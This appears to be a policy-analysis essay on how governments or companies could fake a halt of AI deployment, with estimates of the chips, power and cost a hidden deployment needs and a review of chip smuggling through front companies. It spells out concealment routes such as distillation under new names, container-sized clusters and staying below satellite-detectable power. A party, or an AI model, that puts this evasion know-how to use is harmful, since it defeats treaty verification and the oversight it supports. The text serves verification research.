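# Ways to fake an AI shutdown by relocating, shrinking or disguising deployment

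## What a claimed AI halt covers and what would make it false

A halt claim is a statement by a state or firm that it has stopped running specified AI systems. A government might make one to show that it is keeping an agreement with a rival, and a company might make one to satisfy a regulator or calm the public after an accident. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the claim is true, because much of an AI system is hidden from them and some of it is small enough to carry in a pocket.

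### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference is the computation that turns an input, such as a question or a piece of faulty code, into an output using the finished model. A developer trains a given version more or less once but runs inference for every request. Deployment means running a finished model to do work, for outside users or for its owner.

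Both kinds of computation use AI chips, which are processors built for heavy arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. Operators install them, often by the thousand, in data centers that supply power, cooling and network links. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure any stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips in 8-bit arithmetic and puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Honest counts of the same chips can therefore differ somewhat, depending on which arithmetic they use.

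An "AI halt" can mean a halt to development, which stops the creation of new models, or a halt to deployment, which switches off existing ones. Most detailed proposals concern development. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and leave existing AI in service. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their current models under the treaty. A firm could run every data center at full load and truthfully say that it had halted development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, includes deployment in its example of a halt, but only "large-scale" deployment, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months.

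### What a hidden deployment needs

Anyone who wants to keep a model running after announcing its shutdown needs a copy of the weights, AI chips with power and cooling, people to run them, and someone to use the output.

The weights are the easiest part of an AI deployment to move. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights per model at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte each, they take up a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes, which fits on drives that one person can carry. Copying also leaves the original in place. An inspector at a declared site (a data center reported to the other side and open to agreed checks) who watches the owner delete the file cannot tell from that whether the owner made a copy last year.

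Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set two conditions for checking any rule about inference: the verifier must know of every running copy of the model, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. In a complete halt, the number of running copies should be zero. They think the most promising method is to confine the weights to a few monitored data centers, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out. That security has to be in place before the halt, because it can't recover copies that have already been taken. If the weights previously moved freely between sites, an analyst should probably assume that a determined cheater has them.

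Chips are hard to move quietly because they are expensive and countable, and removing one from a declared site leaves an empty slot. Wherever a chip goes, it draws power and gives off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. People are also hard to move quietly, since anyone who installs or repairs the machines can talk. But Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programs and interviews would reliably expose a small deployment, because it needs so few people.

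A cheater gains nothing from AI output unless someone uses it, and getting it to that user may leave a trace, meaning any record, physical sign or testimony that an outsider could use to discover the deployment. Scher and Thiergart expect broad economic or military use of a powerful model to be noticeable. They say AI development and cyber operations may not be, and a government cheating in secret might well want a model for those uses.

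### How the wording decides what counts as faking

Suppose a firm announces that it has "shut down Model X" after using X's outputs to train a smaller model that keeps much of X's ability (distillation). It may also have stored the new model's weights with fewer bits each to save memory (quantization). The following week, customers get nearly the same service under a different name. The announcement is literally true, but it would have been false had it covered "Model X and any model trained on its outputs". A treaty about training would not necessarily prevent this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no report or approval for training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a small enough distillation run would break no training limit.

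A state might declare that no entity within its jurisdiction is running the model while a subsidiary of one of its companies runs the same weights on rented chips in a third country. Whether the declaration is false depends on whether jurisdiction follows territory or ownership, which lawyers could argue about for years. Wording based on control ("any entity that the party owns, directs or pays, wherever the chips are") settles the question, but it makes the state answer for operations that it may have trouble seeing.

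In the third case a firm withdraws its chatbot and closes access for outside programmers, but keeps the model writing code for its own engineers. The firm can truthfully say that the model is no longer available to the public, but it would be lying if it said the model was no longer running. Outsiders who test the firm's products will not detect this use, and Baker and colleagues list disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research among the large deployments that such tests would miss. The law is not much help so far. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has properly worked out what its duties mean at the level of inference. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats a developer's use of its own models as needing separate risk reports, which is a start,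 but someone would still have to check what the developer reports.

Broad wording has drawbacks. A ban on "any model derived from X" might cover a harmless spam filter, and each extension of the ban gives inspectors more places to search. Still, the analyst needs the exact wording before the search begins, because evidence that a model is running somewhere disproves the claim only if the claim ruled out that model, operator and use.

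### When cheating pays

Verification researchers often assume a covert cheater, meaning a party that breaks an agreement only in ways it expects to keep secret, because being exposed even once would harm it. The idea comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies how parties who distrust each other can jointly compute something from their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either parties who follow the rules while trying to learn each other's data, or parties who will do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fit neither description, because they will cheat but cannot tolerate the disgrace of being caught.

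Their definition therefore allows cheating to succeed sometimes, as long as the honest parties have a fair chance of detecting it. A deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1, sets the minimum chance. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. Requiring a fair chance of detection instead of certainty made the protocols far more efficient. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same adversary model to AI agreements between rival nations, where efficient checks matter for the same reason.

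Applied to a halt, the reasoning comes down to three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that others detect the hidden deployment, *C* the cost of exposure to the cheater, and *G* the gain the cheater expects. The checks deter cheating when

*q* × *C* > *G*.

Say a firm expects a hidden service to bring in $200 million over a year, and expects exposure to cost it $1 billion in fines and lost contracts. Deterrence then requires a detection chance above 20%. If inspectors come once and have a 6% chance of finding the service, the expected cost is $60 million and cheating pays. If they come four times, with an independent 6% chance each time, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.94<sup>4</sup>, or about 22%. The expected cost rises to about $219 million and cheating no longer pays. (The figures are invented. The point is that individually weak checks add up.)

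The margin is thin, though, and if the firm can pass off half of all discoveries as malfunctions, the useful detection chance falls to about 11% and cheating becomes worthwhile again. This is a real problem for AI because tiny rounding differences make a model's outputs look noisy, and a cheater can blame a mismatch on the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* removes much of that excuse by showing that modern inference software gives results identical to the last bit, if the verifier knows a list of key settings.

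The detection chance needed to deter cheating also depends on whether a caught cheater keeps its gains. The strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions requires that the cheater get nothing, and they compare the laxer versions to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. If the firm above had to hand back its $200 million on top of the penalty, the required detection chance would drop from 20% to *G*/(*G* + *C*), about 17%. With AI, confiscation will often be impossible, because nobody can take back completed research or stolen secrets.

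In this model, *q* cannot exceed 1, so no inspection can deter a party that would gain more by cheating than it would lose by being exposed. A government that expects secret AI to decide a war may be in that position. It might also leave the agreement openly, which Scher and colleagues treat as a problem for sanctions and other enforcement.

### Why the research is about training, and what carries over

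Ansari calls existing rules on AI computing "a governance of training". The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a now revoked US order both count the computation used to train a model, and neither attaches any duty to running it. This made sense when a few laboratories trained all the leading models in a few very long runs. Verification research has also focused on training. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, described ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, and left unauthorized deployment to future work. More recently, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter can detect synchronized training hidden inside a declared inference workload. This helps verify a halt on development but not a halt on deployment, where the inference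 itself is the violation.

Inference is in most ways easier to hide than training. Training a leading model requires thousands of connected chips for months, and a run that stops early may yield little of value. Inference typically needs far fewer chips, separate copies of a model can run in separate buildings, and the output is useful from the first hour. But a hidden deployment has to continue for as long as the cheater wants the benefit, while a training run eventually ends. Each additional month gives inspectors another chance to find the deployment and unhappy employees another chance to report it.

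Verification methods for a training ban carry over best to a deployment halt when they concern the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping registration, and finding undeclared existing chips. All three apply to inference, which runs on the same hardware. But they conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first task to fail as facilities get smaller. This is a bigger problem for a deployment halt than for a training ban, because deployment can run in a much smaller facility.

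A total halt may be the easiest rule to check at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a whole facility as a dependable last resort, and when the power is off, the verifier doesn't need to work out what the chips are computing. But if the halt covers only one model and the chips stay on for others, the verifier must learn something about what the chips are doing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

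Some methods of checking the work itself also transfer from training to inference. Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could extend checks on declared training, such as re-running a sample of it, to large-scale inference. This tests whether the declared work matched the owner's description, but it will not find a data center or group of chips left out of the report. Other methods do not transfer. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on the data flowing between groups of chips, partly because these limits would block large training runs while allowing text inference.

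*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in the computing used for deployment would reduce the need for power-intense data centers and derail governance by training thresholds. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference directly. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

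### The routes, and who can take them

A cheater can keep chips out of the count by stockpiling them, smuggling them, or buying, owning or renting them through a front company that keeps the cheater's name out of the records. This already happens under export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The cheater can also move the work to data centers abroad, hide a data center at home, or replace the halted model with a smaller one. A smaller model is easier to run across small clusters and personal devices. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation shifts inference from the cloud, where providers can check their customers, to private hardware. The cheater can also leave the chips in place and pass the AI work off as permitted computing. As Baker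 and colleagues point out, a cheater who wants to avoid detection will go for the weakest point, so the *q* that matters is the chance of detection on the best-hidden route.

States and firms have different means of faking a halt. Scher describes a covert state project as highly competent at security, perhaps with secret data centers, and perhaps unknown to inspectors. A state can classify the work, power the site from its own plants and threaten to imprison staff who disclose it. A firm usually can't do any of this. The established developers in Scher's account are known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. They also have auditors, landlords, employees who can resign, and a home government that may want to catch them.

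Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents. The simplest way for a company of that size to cheat is to mislabel a small part of what it already runs, whereas a state with few chips must first acquire some. The worst case for an inspector is a state and a firm acting together, because state secrecy then hides the firm's chips and the government that would normally police the firm is helping it.

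## How much computing a hidden deployment needs

An inspector who doubts a halt claim should first estimate roughly how many chips might be hidden, because 30 chips and 30,000 chips leave very different traces. One formula gives the fewest chips that can run the model at all, and another gives the number needed for a given amount of work. A hidden deployment has to meet both requirements, so the estimate is the larger of the two numbers.

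### The smallest base that can run the model

To run a model at a useful speed, the operator has to fit all its weights (also called parameters) into the fast memory attached to the AI chips.

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes 1,000 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so holding the weights takes at least 13 of them. H100s usually come eight to a machine. Two machines (16 H100s) have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for working memory.

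Working memory holds intermediate results for all the text in each open conversation, so it grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates this memory use for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. A request of about 8,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs roughly 0.28 GB. The spare 280 GB could in principle hold a thousand such requests, but fewer than 70 if each ran to 128,000 tokens. Kimi's design compresses this data heavily, and other designs may need far more memory. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) imagines a future model ten times larger that needs about 25 GB for each 20,000-token conversation.

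Storing the weights at half a byte each halves the first term. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Kimi at about 500 GB in this form. One copy then needs eight H200s (an H100 with more memory) or four of the newer B200s. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) likewise finds that the smallest Nvidia setup for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, is one eight-chip machine costing about $350,000. So the minimum for a large open-weight model is around 8 to 16 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 16 H100s.

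### From work to chips

Beyond that minimum, the number of chips depends on how much text the model has to produce.

chips = simultaneous users or agents × tokens per second each ÷ tokens per second per chip

An agent here is a copy of the model that works through a long task by itself, such as finding and fixing bugs in a program. The first two numbers depend on what the cheater wants. The third is harder to estimate, because the same chip can produce 50 tokens per second or 2,000 depending on how the operator uses it.

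Inference has two stages. The chips first process the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the output one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory again for each token. This stage is therefore usually limited by how fast the memory can deliver data.

Most large open-weight models are also sparse, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. Each token therefore takes much less computation, but the model needs just as much memory, because the next token may use a different part.

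Batching, which means serving many users with each pass through the weights, saves the most chip time. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 GB200 chips (a newer Nvidia generation), generating one output token for each of 100 users takes about 0.92 milliseconds. Doing the same for 800 users takes about 1.27 milliseconds, only 38% longer. Above about 870 users per rack, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches bring no further gain. A small hidden deployment will rarely have that many users, so it gets less out of each chip than a commercial service does.

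### Measured speeds

The best public evidence from a working service comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published an account of its inference system on March 1, 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover all of DeepSeek's traffic over 24 hours. The system processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. A machine with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, could process about 73,700 input tokens per second or generate about 14,800 output tokens per second. The output rate per chip was therefore about 1,850 tokens per second.

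The 1,850 figure is too high for sizing a whole deployment because it leaves out the machines that were reading. Dividing the day's totals by the two rates gives about 96 machines for reading and 131 for writing, or some 1,800 chips altogether, with an average output of about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. The conditions also favored high output. The average context (the text the model has to take into account) was about 5,000 tokens, users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, and the system had already processed and stored 56% of its input. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek also spread the writing stage over groups of 144 chips, which a small operator can't do.

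*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running models, shows how much batching matters. On a cluster of 96 H100s, the writing stage reached about 2,800 tokens per second per chip with 2,000-token inputs. This was 5.2 times the per-chip rate of H100s in groups of 16, which works out to roughly 535. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, while *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* gives about $21 for one machine with 16 users. The two figures rest on different cost assumptions, but batching explains most of the hundredfold gap.

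SemiAnalysis' measurements from May 2026 are probably the most useful for a small base. SemiAnalysis ran Kimi on a single machine with eight H200s, using inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. With 4 simultaneous users, each got 91 output tokens per second, or a combined 46 per chip. With 32 users, each got 29 (115 per chip), and with 64, each got 17 (133 per chip). SemiAnalysis' own per-chip totals are about nine times higher, apparently because they also count input tokens. Anyone who puts one of those totals into the formula as if it were output will underestimate the size of the base by the same factor.

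### Power and price per chip

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* The chips themselves use only 70 MW of that, and the servers around them and the network use the rest.

Other sources give similar figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1,275 watts per H100 at the server and about 1,450 with other computing equipment included. Cooling and losses in the building multiply the total by 1.1 to 1.7. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which studies how to find undeclared data centers through the electricity grid, puts the draw of 20,000 chips at 32 MW, or 1.6 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kW per chip.

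Dean estimates that owning an H100 costs about $40,000 in total, which is close to the per-chip price of a $350,000 eight-chip machine (about $44,000). Epoch AI assumes that large customers paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-hour in 2024. At $2 an hour, renting one chip for a year costs about $17,500.

### Three cases

Suppose a small state unit runs 100 agents, each writing 30 tokens per second around the clock, or 2.6 million tokens a day. That seems plausible given Epoch AI's figures for heavy users. Meta employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and the spending limit for some Apple engineers would buy about 25 million a day from Kimi. Together, the unit's agents would write 3,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured 115 tokens per second per chip with 32 users per machine. At that rate, the unit needs about 26 chips, or 32 when rounded up to whole machines. They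 would draw less than 50 kW, about as much as three dozen American homes.

**Ten thousand agents for a research or cyber program** need 300,000 tokens per second. That is enough work to batch well, so DeepSeek's 1,070 tokens per second per chip is a better starting point. But agents read more than chat users do. Epoch AI cites an average input of around 25,000 tokens for coding agents, five times DeepSeek's average context. If the computing needed per token rises in proportion, the rate falls to about 200 tokens per second per chip and the program needs 1,500 chips. This estimate may be too high, since agents reread the same text repeatedly and the system can reuse much of its earlier work.

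**A public service with ten million daily users** would need about 1,730 chips at DeepSeek's rate, assuming each user makes ten requests a day and gets 800 tokens back each time, the average output that Epoch AI cites. Those requests produce 80 billion tokens a day, or 926,000 per second, and the estimate doubles that rate to cover the busiest hour.

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 10 million daily users |
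|---|---|---|---|
| Output needed (tokens per second) | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1,850,000 at peak |
| Output per chip (tokens per second) | 115 | 200 | 1,070 |
| Chips | 32 | 1,500 | 1,730 |
| Power, at 1.3 to 1.5 kW per chip | 42–48 kW | 1,950–2,250 kW | 2,250–2,600 kW |
| Cost to buy, at $40,000 per chip | $1.3 million | $60 million | $69 million |
| Cost to rent for a year, at $2 per hour | $0.6 million | $26 million | $30 million |

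In this example, 10,000 agents need almost as many chips as ten million people because each agent writes nonstop, producing more than 300 times the 8,000 tokens a day that each person receives. Each of the agent's tokens also takes more computing because the agent has more text to take into account.

OpenAI's fleet provides a check on the table's estimate for the public service. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts its user base at around one billion. At that ratio, ten million users would need 4,800 chips, nearly three times the figure in the table. OpenAI's models may need more computing than DeepSeek's, and many of its users surely ask for more than ten short answers a day. A range of 1,700 to 5,000 chips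 seems reasonable.

### Which assumptions matter most

The length of the text a model processes has the largest effect on how much computing it needs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second running a model like Kimi with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. If the same fortyfold drop applied to DeepSeek's rate, the 10,000 agents would need about 11,000 chips instead of 1,500. But Epoch AI assumes that every request is processed from scratch, so the actual slowdown for agents should be smaller.

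How much each agent writes is almost as important, so the number of agents alone doesn't determine how much computing they need. If each agent wrote a million tokens a day, Meta's average, the 10,000 agents would need fewer than 600 chips, but they would need more than 14,000 if each wrote 25 million, the most that the Apple engineers' allowance would buy.

The halted model may also need more computation per token than the open-weight models behind these measurements. Kimi needs about 64 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which would take roughly 1.6 to 9 times as many chips. A cheater could avoid this by switching to a smaller model, at some loss of ability.

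A deployment on newer hardware needs fewer chips and less power. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured 13,386 output tokens per second per GB200 in the writing stage, 4.8 times its H100 result. At that ratio, the 10,000 agents would fit on about 310 chips drawing 650 kW, less than a third of the power in the table. Older or weaker chips would increase both requirements. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) measured only about 700 output tokens per second per H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, although that test used inputs twice as long.

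A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s by arithmetic speed, but it matched nearly five in this test. An inspector who converts a missing stock of new chips into H100-equivalents could therefore underestimate the inference it can support by about half.

The number of chips needed also depends on how fast each user must get answers. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists results for Kimi K3, a later model, on coding work, where raising the speed for each user from 100 to 150 tokens per second cut the total output per chip from 4,051 to 2,075 tokens per second. A secret program that can wait overnight for answers may run its agents slowly in large batches and need fewer chips than a company whose customers expect quick replies.

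Software improves so quickly that old estimates are unsafe to rely on. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that a new 1.6-trillion-parameter model's throughput on B200s rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks, with no change in hardware. The exact power per chip hardly matters compared with all this, since the plausible values differ by only about a factor of two.

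The 10,000 agents could therefore need anywhere from a few hundred chips to somewhat over ten thousand. The program will not fit in a cupboard, but it does not need one of the giant data centers that companies build for training.

### What could continue on a small base

The 100-agent unit could keep running almost anywhere. It needs four machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. It wouldn't need many staff either. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the unit's 32 chips would be interrupted about once every nine weeks, and 1,500 chips about once every day and a half. Work that depends on a few good answers, such as intelligence analysis or looking for weaknesses in a rival's software,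 could therefore continue through a halt on very little hardware.

A state or a large firm could run a cyber program with 10,000 agents. The program would draw about 2 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellites can readily detect a facility, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. At 1.5 kW per chip, 10 MW supports about 6,700 H100s, enough for about 44,000 agents on the same assumptions. Newer chips would support several times more agents on the same power.

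AI research is harder to hide because it needs chips for experiments as well as for running the agents. Dean's best guess is that a leading AI company in late 2027 will use 6% of its computing to run research agents and 35% for their experiments. At that ratio, 10,000 agents running on 1,500 chips would need almost 9,000 more chips for experiments. Together, the chips would draw 13 to 15 MW, enough that satellites could detect the site unless the operator split it up.

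A public service with ten million users could run on relatively little computing power, but it could continue after a fake shutdown only if those users didn't realize which model was answering them. A company the size of OpenAI couldn't keep its whole business going in secret. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly a thousand times as much as the 10,000-agent program.

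## Chips kept out of the count by stockpiling, smuggling and front-company buyers

The 10,000-agent program described above needs anywhere from a few hundred chips to about 11,000. To run it through a halt, a cheater must have that many chips outside its declared sites. It might have stockpiled them before the agreement, smuggled them across a border, or bought them through a front company. Nobody can count hidden chips directly, but an outsider can set an upper limit by subtraction:

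largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips confirmed at declared sites − chips confirmed broken or destroyed

The first two numbers are in the millions, while the hidden stock may be a few thousand chips, so a small error in either number can be larger than the hidden stock itself.

### Counting by subtraction

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten published a rough version of this calculation. They subtracted the 15.7 million AI chips that Epoch AI had traced to named companies from the 20.2 million produced worldwide. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else. They think more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

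The chip figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's computing power, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million, or 5.5%. The number of physical chips is smaller because newer ones count for more. If the missing million were all GB200s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, inspectors would be looking for only 400,000 chips.

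Epoch AI traced these chips to owners through financial estimates, without following them to a building. Its methodology starts with what chip makers report to investors, such as Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the others, checks the result against what each company spends on equipment, and converts dollars into chips. This is a sensible way to estimate who has most of the world's computing power, but it can't show that a particular company has declared everything it owns. A separate Epoch AI catalog of large data centers, which Koopmanschap and Barten also cite, gives locations for only 15% of the total. The public record gives at best a probable owner, and no address, for the other 17 million H100-equivalents.

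Epoch AI's ownership figures have other limits for an inspector. They assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. They don't show which country the chips are in. Epoch generally counts a chip when the maker books the sale. That can be when a server assembler takes delivery, weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on.

The error margins are larger than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten are left with. Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips (TPUs) alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The final million is therefore a judgment about how far better research could get, and nobody has measured it. This judgment is fairly reasonable, since the "other" owners include some large and well-known companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has 850 MW of active data center capacity, enough to power about 570,000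 to 650,000 H100s at 1.3 to 1.5 kW each, or nearly a fifth of the 3.36 million.

But a known owner can cheat too. If a company with 5 million H100-equivalents leaves 1% of them off its declaration, it has 50,000 undeclared, and Koopmanschap and Barten's method would count them all as traced. To check a large firm's claim that it has halted, it is more useful to compare the firm's declaration with its suppliers' sales records.

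Their sum also leaves out broken chips. There seem to be no good public figures on how fast AI chips wear out, and with any allowance for failures, an owner could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. An agreement can deal with this fairly simply by requiring an inspector to see each dead chip before it is subtracted.

Any such count goes out of date quickly. The 20.2 million figure appears to describe the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

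### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best evidence on chips that have dropped out of the count comes from US export controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

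The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations, covers chips leaving the legal supply chain, while resale evidence covers chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals would match if the evidence were perfect.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and increased it for unnoticed smuggling. Because every input is uncertain, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input thousands of times and records the spread of results.

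A hand calculation comes surprisingly close to the simulation. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Taking three quarters of the first, half of the second and all of the small cases leaves about 190,000. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that reports are 80% accurate and that 25% of smuggling comes to light, so:

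190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The simulation's median for this side is 530,000. If only 10% of smuggling comes to light, the same sum gives 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it gives 190,000. Epoch AI's own 90% range for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million. In other words, the assumed detection rate accounts for almost the whole spread, and there isn't much behind it. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where about 25% of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33% do. (Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%.)

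For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US also restricted the H20 and one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers a reporter could find, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The resulting median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

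Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either simulation, because averaging lets a high draw from one offset a low draw from the other. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, which is doubtful because several brokers appear in both sets of cases. More importantly, both methods would probably miss a government that obtained chips for itself, since it would not need dealers and would prefer to avoid journalists. Epoch AI acknowledges that schemes arranged entirely by the end user are harder for reporters to see.

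Other estimates are closely related, so they are weaker confirmation than they appear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's resale model borrows heavily from the CNAS model. The three estimates differ mainly in how many of the chips they count as newer, faster models.

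Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for Chinese owners. Their recorded buyers are outside China, so most are presumably among the 3.36 million chips that belong to "other" owners. If so, the median estimate of smuggled chips implies that about a fifth of that category is really in China.

This is far more than a hidden deployment needs. If 10,000 agents need 1,500 H100s, 660,000 could run 440 deployments of that size. Chinese companies seem to have bought most of these chips for ordinary commercial use, rather than for a secret government reserve, and buying and selling them is legal in China. They would become a hidden stock only if the government joined a halt and then didn't declare them, either by choice or because it didn't know where they were.

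### Who bought the chips, and how they were found out

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling servers to China (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The buyer on paper was reportedly OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok, which received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, whose allegations are unproven, brokers passed most of the servers on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

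The size of OBON's orders should have been a warning. Its servers would have needed over 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors allege that the front company couldn't have stored or used what it was buying. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the firm, but the public learned of it only much later, when the charges came out, so estimates that depend on public cases will always lag behind the smuggling.

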